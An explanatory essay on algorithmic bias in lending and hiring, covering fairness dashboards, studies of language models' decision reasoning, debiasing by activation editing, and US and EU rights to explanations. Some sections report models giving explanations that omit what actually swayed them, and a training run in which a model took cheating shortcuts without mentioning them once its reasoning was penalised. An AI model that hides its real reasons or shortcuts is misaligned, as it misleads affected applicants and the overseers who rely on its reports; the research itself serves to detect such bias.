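Farah's explanation covered only her own refusal, so she could not learn from it that women scored lower than men. A tool that compares groups avoids this problem if people can read it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Their dashboard, FairAware, assessed a program that suggests vacancies to candidates. The 10,000 candidates were fictional, and the researchers had built in biases related to age, sex and language.

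The dashboard did not explain individual decisions. It gave each group four scores:

- how often the program suggested vacancies to that group, compared with the average
- how often it did so, compared with the most favoured group
- how consistently it treated similar candidates
- how often changing a characteristic such as sex would have changed the result

It also combined these into an overall fairness score, and users could decide how much each of the four should count.

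Participants chose a characteristic and had to name the group that the program treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Those who succeeded were somewhat younger. The main predictor of success was how long participants spent on the task, while how well they understood the scores did not predict it.

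The researchers measured understanding with questions about what the scores meant and how they would change. The median result was 40% before participants used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. How well people thought they understood it was only weakly related to how well they did (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match). People already familiar with fairness measures tended to think they understood it better (a correlation of 0.51), but their answers were hardly more accurate. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

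The dashboard displayed the scores side by side, so people could find the worst-treated group without much understanding. That may be enough to report a possible problem, but choosing between fairness measures or judging whether an employer can justify a difference requires more understanding, and the people most confident about doing so may be mistaken about what the numbers mean. Verheyden and colleagues therefore recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group received fewer suggestions.

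## Do the reasons a language model gives reveal its biases?

A language model can write out reasons for its own decisions, which a scoring formula cannot do. If a lender gives the model an application and asks it to think step by step, the model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and ends with "approve" or "reject". This looks like the explanation Ana wants, written in ordinary sentences without SHAP or a list of counterfactuals.

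A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, one word at a time, and it calculates each word from all the text so far, including the applicant's name. The name can therefore affect whether the model describes a debt as manageable or worrying, even if the reasons never mention it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, was an early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what biased its answer. The researchers wrote prompts with example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and gave explanations that supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

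### Pairs of applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model's reasons leave out. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's sex. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor. For example, it changes "Christopher" and "he" to "Christina" and "she".
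3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test checks whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than in the other.
5. A further model checks whether the reasons in the flipped pairs cite the factor as a justification. If more than 30% do, the researchers drop the factor, because the model is fairly open about it.

The direction of the flips matters because language models choose words partly at random, so some decisions would flip even if nothing relevant had changed. Random flips should go both ways about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

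> test statistic = (flips in one direction − flips in the other)² ÷ total number of flips

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs and reaches different decisions on the two versions in 100 of them (invented figures). In 70 of these pairs it accepts only the woman, and in 30 only the man. The statistic is (70 − 30)² ÷ 100 = 16, and a value that high would occur by chance about 6 times in 100,000. The acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher for the woman's version (40 ÷ 1,000). The researchers tested dozens of factors for each model, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, a result counts only if the probability of it occurring by chance is below 1 in 1,000.

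Each pair lets someone outside the model ask a contrastive question, namely why it approved one application but rejected the other. Ana had to find a comparator like Ben and then argue about whether he was the right one, but the researchers can write a comparator who differs in only one respect. They also don't have to rely on the model's own account. However, their answer is about the model's decisions in general. A single flipped pair may be random, so it can't prove that sex or religion decided one applicant's case.

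### What the models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3). The table shows the factors that significantly changed the models' decisions but that the models mostly left out of their reasons.

| Decision | Who had the advantage | Models affected | Advantage in percentage points |
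|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Job interview | Black applicants, or those with names common among Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Job interview | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loan | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loan | People who wrote correct English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loan | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
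| University place | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University place | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The average effect was 3.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with the same debt and income, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

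Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor who earned 156,564 dollars a year and wanted to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called his income "exceptionally high for a janitor", cited possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Someone who read only the rejection would find the suspicion reasonable, because the inconsistency is visible only when the two responses are compared.

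The reasons did reveal many other factors that affected the models' decisions, such as how near a candidate lived to the job. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants, secretly in 40 cases and openly in another 40. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones.

About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. This is probably because the formula for these intervals treats the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, so it suits this design better. More seriously, the rewritten applications may differ in more than one respect. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, and some flawed pairs probably remain.

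### A shift is not yet discrimination

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is wrong. They treat each shift as something to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination. Spanish could be useful in some jobs, although the advertised job didn't ask for it and a further test suggested the model was partly responding to ethnicity or culture. A lender has little reason to care about grammar, and a penalty for mistakes may put immigrants at a disadvantage, so writing style could be a proxy for immigrant status. A preference for one ethnic group over another with identical finances is the hardest to defend. It makes no difference that the preference favours minorities, because European law also protects members of the majority from direct discrimination. In the Finnish case, for example, the borrower lost points for being a man.

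All the shifts linked to sex or ethnicity favoured women and minorities. In a well-known American experiment from 2004, by contrast, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often. The cause of the shifts is unclear, but safety training may be part of it. Models' explanations can evidently omit a well-meant influence as completely as a prejudice. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested models with questions such as which of two people had behaved calmly. GPT-4o and Claude were much more likely to answer "unknown" if the question gave the two people's genders. Their explanations never mentioned this effect, and Claude's typically cited a lack of information.

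### Do some models disclose more?

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes argued that an applicant would add diversity. In loan decisions, it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study's check counts a factor as cited even when the model says it didn't affect the decision, so Grok's short list of hidden biases doesn't prove that its decisions were fairer. If such a statement were false, it would also mislead an applicant more than not mentioning the factor at all.

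Arcuschin and colleagues found that training a model to reason at length did not make its explanations more revealing. They compared QwQ-32B, which had this training, with a related model that did not. The two models cited almost the same share of factors and had the same number of hidden biases in loan decisions, though not the same ones.

Training can even make a model's reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to a newer model. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty on the written reasoning cut words about cheating shortcuts by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It did not involve discrimination,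 but it suggests that developers who penalise a model for mentioning race may get one that still uses race without mentioning it.

Newer models still change their decisions in response to such cues. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often decisions moved for or against people when the prompt conveyed their gender through a puzzle. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, shifts against people outnumbered shifts in their favour by 8.5 points for men and 6.6 for women. In Gemini 3 Flash, favourable shifts outnumbered unfavourable ones by 6.3 points for men and 8.9 for women. The margins of error are too wide to show that either model favoured one sex, so these results do not confirm the advantage for women found in older models.

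### Changing the model instead of asking it

Instructions not to discriminate may not remove a bias that a model's reasons don't reveal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs with different names, along with one of four warnings against bias, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In simple prompts with these warnings, the gaps in interview rates between groups almost disappeared. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its website or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted all the language about diversity from the company description.

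With the description of Meta in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap came back, even when they reasoned first, once the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Their reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for all 63 CVs where changing the candidate's race or sex had flipped the decision, and none of it acknowledged either.

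They then changed the models themselves. As a language model processes text, it represents each word by a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gives a *direction*, a combination of numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for the other. They moved every word's activations to the midpoint along this direction:

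> new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

In an invented model with only two numbers per word, suppose the first number is the direction for race. It averages 6 in texts about one group and 2 in texts about the other, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing the first number with 4 turns activations of (5, 3) into (4, 3) and (1, 7) into (4, 7), so that number no longer distinguishes the groups, while the second is unchanged. The researchers did this for race and sex in every layer of the model. Setting the position to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

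The method reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1 point. It also lowered the four models' scores on a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two of them and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The method also worked when a university served as a proxy for race. Some CVs had no name that suggested the candidate's race but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models preferred the CVs that mentioned historically Black universities. The same change to the activations removed most of this preference, even though the researchers had found the directions in invented texts that didn't involve these universities. Deleting names from the CVs would not have removed the preference. The result is also good evidence that the models were reacting to race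 and not just to the universities' prestige.

So knowing how a model works internally can help correct a bias that its stated reasons don't reveal, but this requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could change only models whose internals are public, which excluded GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. A rejected job applicant can't change any of these models. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two sexes, mostly without detailed job descriptions.

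The method would not solve Farah's problem either. If a model gives credit for years in the current job, women who have left jobs to look after children will still do worse, even if the model can't tell that they are women. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a model's mortgage decisions look fair but the model contains a hidden bias that can affect them. Comparing decisions alone could miss such a bias until a different prompt brought it out.

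### Refusal letters for different groups

A lender could keep an ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to explain its decisions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether such explanations are equally good for everyone. They trained models without protected attributes on data about German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. They picked 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset and calculated SHAP values. Five language models then turned the three most important inputs into a short letter.

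Each language model wrote letters under three conditions: given the person's real protected attributes, given none, and given a version with one attribute swapped. If swapping an attribute changes the letter, the attribute itself caused the change. If the difference between groups remains when the model isn't given the attribute, it must come from the rest of the person's data.

Most mistakes about the reasons came from the rest of the data. The most common mistake was to present a fact that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether an input helped or hurt the applicant 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. In the Saudi data, having 1 to 5 years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, apparently on the assumption that employers want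 more experience. The model made this mistake for men and women alike, but women were twice as likely to have 1 to 5 years of experience, so its letters were right about the most important input for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

The protected attributes caused most of the differences in what the letters covered and how they sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law applicants that race or gender had played no part, but only 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the model saw their race, and 28% when it did not. GPT-4o mini told some pupils in poor health that their health had affected the result, although the prompt said that the scoring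 model had not used it. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively to boys than to girls.

A more accurate language model fixes the first kind of problem and withholding protected attributes mostly fixes the second, but doing only one isn't enough. Without the attributes, GPT-4o mini got more facts wrong in women's letters about the Saudi data, with 84% of the stated values correct instead of 96%. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they used the two most expensive models and withheld the attributes. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers to keep applicants' data private may therefore send worse explanations.

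With 100 people per dataset and one letter per person in each condition, the study could have missed smaller differences. It measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a list designed for product reviews, a crude method for letters about credit risk. No applicants read the letters, so it isn't known whether a missing detail or a gloomier tone would make someone less likely to challenge a refusal.

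## What can a refused applicant do with an explanation?

American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s, and the European Union has added its own rights since 2018. An applicant can use these reasons to improve her chances next time or to challenge the refusal. American legislators also hoped that having to give reasons would make lenders less likely to discriminate.

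### Half a century of refusal letters

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A Senate report argued that lenders would be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also said that applicants would learn where their credit was weak and correct mistakes.

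Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs, applied in 1980 for a $12,000 loan to buy a BMW. General Motors' finance company refused him in a form letter, giving the reason that his "credit references are insufficient". Its staff had actually decided that his credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the loan required. They had also relied on a credit report that listed one of his current jobs as a past one, but the letter did not mention it.

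In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the reason in the company's refusal letter was misleading or, at best, too vague. Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct errors or guard against discrimination. The company explained itself better when he telephoned, but the court held that this did not make up for the letter.

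The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on these letters, *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires the main reasons a lender gives to accurately describe what the lender considered or scored, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But a lender need not say how or why something counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The Senate report had promised more. In one of its examples, an applicant learns that she has not lived in the area long enough.

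An American lender could tell Ana "income, area of residence, length of employment". She would not learn how many points she lost for each. But the commentary forbids leaving out any main reason, so the lender could not mention her income and omit area A, as it could if it chose which counterfactual explanation to give her.

It is hard to say whether the letters have reduced discrimination. Congress used the same Act to ban racial discrimination in lending and to make lenders give reasons for refusals, so even a sharp fall in discrimination afterwards would not show which measure had worked. *An Empirical Analysis of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* drew on a national survey of consumers, but a survey alone cannot show how lenders would have behaved without the duty to explain. The evidence on whether lenders comply is better. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements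 related to adverse action notifications* (2025), examiners said lenders frequently fail to give accurate or sufficiently specific reasons. Fischl made the same complaint more than forty years earlier.

The duty to give reasons still stood in late 2026. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal letters, including one on decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty comes from the Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B.

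A change to the law on discrimination matters more. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July 2026, amends other parts of the regulation. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the CFPB asserts in the new rule that the Act does not cover neutral practices that harm a protected group, roughly what Europeans call indirect discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

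In the United States, Ana could therefore still find out that her address counted against her. But unless the court overturns the rule, she could not use Regulation B to argue that the area deduction is unlawful because it disproportionately harms an ethnic minority. Other federal or state laws might help her.

### What Europeans can ask for

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most to a refused applicant. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Under Article 22, an organisation can make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in.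 Only a recital, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision itself.

Credit scoring seemed to fall between these rules. An agency could say that it only supplied a score and made no decision, while the bank could say that it had not calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A refused loan applicant had asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score, and SCHUFA only outlined its method, calling the rest a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

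The same court considered what an explanation must contain in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found CK's credit too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, and the two sides then fought over whether it had done so. The Court ruled that:

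- the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form
- handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, does not meet this requirement
- it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result
- a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

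The third point describes something close to a counterfactual explanation, but Ana's lender would arguably still have to mention the area as well as her income, because the deduction is one of the principles it actually applied.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is easier for an applicant to use. It covers credit checks that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the check, including its logic and risks, can give their own view, and can have a person review the check and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive does not cover mortgages.

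Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal didn't include Article 86 in the delay, but a lender could argue that the right has little effect until the definition of a high-risk system applies.

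### Changing yourself or changing the decision

Suppose Ana learns that an income of 46,000 euros would have been enough. If she earns 40,000, she can look for a raise and apply again, which is called recourse. If she already earns 46,000 but the lender recorded the wrong figure, she can demand that the lender reverse the refusal, which is called contestation.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and tries to become a better risk, whereas one who contests a refusal thinks she was a good risk all along.

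The applicant also needs different information to seek recourse than to complain of discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that advice about recourse is useful only if it concerns something she can change. A complaint of discrimination often concerns something she can't change, such as her sex or ethnicity, so one counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes. Recourse can also put the burden on the wrong person. If Ana gets her loan by moving out of area A, she pays for the move and the lender keeps its rule.

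### When is a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't see the future, so it estimates the chance of repayment and sets a minimum:

> correct decision given the inputs: lend if p(x) > τ
>
> actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

- x is the true information about the applicant, and x̃ is what the lender has on file.
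- p is the real chance that someone with those inputs repays, and p̂ is the model's estimate of it.
- τ (tau) is the lowest chance of repayment that the lender will accept.

A refusal can therefore be wrong because the model is wrong or because the applicant's file contains errors. It can also be correct given the inputs and still turn away someone who would have repaid. The table lists Freiesleben and colleagues' four levels, from the strongest grounds for reversing a refusal to the weakest. The figures are invented and assume that the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment.

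| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person. | Ana would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her inputs justify. | 92% of people with Ana's inputs repay, but the model estimates 88%. |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The decision is wrong for somebody with similar inputs. | The model wrongly accepts an applicant who earns slightly more than Ana. |
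| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimate is wrong for somebody with similar inputs, perhaps without affecting any decision. | The model estimates 95% for that applicant instead of 97%. |

Only the top two are good grounds for reversing Ana's refusal. Almost every model is wrong about some people, so an error about a similar applicant is little evidence that the model was wrong about her.

### Why explanations point only to errors nearby

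People often judge an explanation by a rule of thumb. For example, if an explanation indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved an applicant's chances, she will suspect a fault. Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds for a challenge in this way. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three combinations of a rule of thumb and an explanation method, and assume that each rule is correct.

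**Counterfactuals and similar cases.** Ana may feel that someone earning 46,000 euros is similar enough to her that both should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been accepting the other applicant. A lender can also be justified in treating similar applicants differently, as when it refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

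LIME's explanation might have a higher income lowering Ana's chances. If a higher income can only help, and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, then some of the lender's estimates for profiles similar to Ana's must be wrong, though the errors may be too small to change a decision.

An *anchor* is a set of conditions that almost always produces the same decision for similar applicants. For example, a lender might refuse 95% of similar applicants who live in area A and earn under 42,000 euros. Suppose Ana believes that a clean payment record and 5 years in a job should always be enough for a loan. If more than 5% of the similar applicants meet both the anchor's conditions and Ana's, the lender must be refusing at least one person who deserves a loan by her standard.

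The claim that an explanation can't prove a particular refusal wrong is weaker for anchors. By the paper's definition, Ana's rule would settle her case if it were correct and she met its conditions. But the proof would then come from the rule, not the anchor, and few lenders would accept that such a rule has no exceptions.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The first concerns equally good models that disagree. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 30 would accept Ana and 70 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 70 of them are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

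> chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

This figure shows how much Ana's result depended on which model the lender happened to choose. It doesn't mean there is at least a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was right, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have accepted her, and the lender didn't use one of those. The figure seems a good reason for a person to look at her application again, but it doesn't prove an error.

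An applicant has stronger evidence if the lender used wrong information. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data the lender used and to test other values on the model. If Ana can prove that she earns 46,000 euros and the model accepts her at that income, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Fischl's credit report also contained an error, recording a Sears account in good standing only as an inquiry. Such a test might have helped him, but nobody established whether he would have got the loan with a corrected report.

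An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use. Farah has been in her current job for only 2 years, but she might have spent 12 years with her previous employer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible predictions lead to no more wrong decisions when they use more information than when they use less. But the lender has no model that includes Farah's earlier job, so she has to persuade somebody that it matters. If she succeeds, she gets her loan, but other women still lose points for having changed jobs.

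Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this, because Article 22 lets people give their view and the regulation's idea of an explanation is broad. That is plausible for correcting data and submitting evidence. It is less plausible that a lender must train dozens of extra models, and *Dun & Bradstreet* doesn't require it. They concede that their proposals could be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but reply that if a lender can't give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it shouldn't automate that decision.

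Their standard also leaves out discrimination, as they acknowledge. It concerns only whether the lender predicted repayment correctly, so the man in the Finnish credit case might have had no grounds for complaint under it.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote do include discrimination, and they ask for less proof. Their definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to reverse the decision. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A counterfactual could be a good reason to reopen Ana's case even if it can't show that she should have got the loan.

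They go through three kinds of failure to see whether a counterfactual would reveal them.

Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test. Being told that a better test result would have got him an interview could have helped him claim discrimination, though he would still have had to show that his condition explained the result and did not affect his work. An employer could instead have told him, perhaps just as truthfully, that more work experience would have been enough. Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for choosing explanations that suit the decision-maker.

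An applicant may also need many counterfactuals to check for discrimination. Suppose a woman from an ethnic minority falls 6 points short, and the model gives 3 points for being white and 3 for being a man. Changing only her ethnicity or only her sex would not get her the job, but changing both would. With nine protected attributes, as in Britain, and one alternative value for each, there are 511 combinations of changes to test.

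In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is usually sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

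Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already low enough and would notice the mistake. She wouldn't notice it if the explanation mentioned something else. Huang and Grote think it would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

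They propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own, so that the employer no longer chooses which comparison an applicant sees. Behm could have asked about the personality test and about his race, and ignored any advice to get a PhD.

The number of questions would need to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people. Ana's lender uses a very simple formula, and five well-chosen questions would reveal all of it if each answer included the score. Applicants might then waste their limited questions on the wrong things, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help them, as social workers help people apply for benefits. A case worker who had seen similar complaints might know to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote admit that this help would make counterfactuals much more expensive than their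 supporters had hoped.

### Is a right to an explanation worth the cost?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended such a right in an influential 2022 paper. People depend on banks, employers and public offices whose rules they did not write. To look after their interests, they need to know those rules well enough to plan around them, and they need to be able to object when a rule is unfair or misapplied. Vredenburgh calls this *informed self-advocacy*. It includes recourse and contestation, and it would give Ana a claim to an explanation even if the decision to refuse her was correct.

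Huang and Grote describe several objections to a right to explanation. Taylor argued in 2024 that explanations of algorithms may miss the context or fail to identify what made the difference, and would rather assess a model's effects on society. Karlan and Kugelberg reject the right altogether. Such critics say it requires more openness than people expect from companies, public bodies or even good scientists, and so holds algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. In earlier work, Grote and Paulo doubted that laypeople could understand explanations well enough to use them. They preferred to have independent institutions check whether models are safe, as happens with medicines.

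The complaint about a double standard is weak for credit. A credit supervisor turned Fischl down, and American lenders have to give reasons whether a person or a scoring system made the decision. The objection about what explanations miss is harder to answer, as Farah's case showed. But assessing effects on society would not tell Aisha that her record was wrong. Huang and Grote similarly say that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's ability to act.

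Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights, and that those whom a bad decision hurts most may have the least of all three. A right that few people can use may also make a system look accountable when it isn't, which they called the "transparency fallacy".

The court cases support them. Fischl had a good income, obtained his credit report on the day the refusal arrived and soon found a cheaper loan elsewhere, but the letter wasn't ruled unlawful until 1983. CK had to go to the EU's highest court over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. Few people who need a loan to fix a boiler will pursue a case that far.

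But one person's case can change the rules for others, as *SCHUFA* did for people with credit scores across the EU. The GDPR lets people authorise non-profit organisations to complain on their behalf, and case workers could help with the rest. The law can also require less of applicants. American lenders must either send the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them, whereas under the GDPR people have to know that they can ask. These measures would bring explanations to more people, but they wouldn't do much for someone like Farah, who has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

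### Suspecting discrimination without seeing other cases

Ana at least has a suspicion. If neither she nor Farah can see anyone else's application, the tools differ considerably in what they offer.

| Tool | What Ana could learn or do | What Farah could learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| List of main reasons | Learn that her area counted | Learn that her time in the job counted |
| Counterfactual chosen by the lender | Perhaps learn only that she needed 6,000 euros more | Perhaps learn only that she needed 6,000 euros more |
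| Her own questions to the model | Learn that she would have got the loan at another address | Learn that 5 years in the job would have been enough |
| Share of equally good models that would accept her | Learn how far the result depended on the choice of model | The same |
| Chance to submit more evidence | Show that she is a good risk despite her address | Show that she worked steadily before her current job |

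Ana benefits most from asking her own questions. She can enter an application identical to hers except for an address outside area A, so she doesn't need to know about Ben. Farah benefits less, because the formula has no field for sex that she could change.

Both could then look for public statistics. A census may show that many residents of area A belong to Ana's minority, and labour surveys may show that women more often leave jobs to look after children. These statistics don't describe this lender's applicants, but together with the lender's answers they might be enough to start a case. Under the EU's race equality directive, once a complainant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none.

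The lender may refuse to say more. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin living in Germany, applied twice for the same advertised job, and the company turned her down both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and origin, and wanted to know whom the company had hired. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle her to that information, but that a court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The lender's silence could therefore count against it, though probably only if Ana had other evidence as well.

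## What makes a decision-maker answer for discrimination?

Galina Meister could use the company's silence against it only because she had taken it to court. If Ana asks her lender in writing about the deduction for area A, the lender can explain the rule clearly, say it is happy with the rule and keep refusing people.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, whoever the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The Finnish tribunal was a forum because it judged Svea Ekonomi's scoring, banned it and backed the ban with a conditional fine. Ana can ask questions and form an opinion of the lender, but she cannot impose a fine.

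### Seeing a rule and controlling it

An explanation supplies part of what Bovens requires. It tells the forum what the actor did, but it may not justify the action, and it gives the forum no power. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. One of the ten limits they describe is that transparency achieves little when those who see a problem can't act on it. Another is that an organisation can bury important facts under unimportant ones, as in the bar exam experiment, where accurate details hid a model's use of race and sex.

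A forum also needs to know that the lender really used the rule it describes. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way of proving this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Applied to Ana's lender, it would go roughly like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to its formula. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the formula from it, and the lender can't swap the formula later without anyone noticing.
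2. The lender scores Ana.
3. It publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check that the sealed formula turns Ana's data into 44 points but reveals nothing else about the formula.

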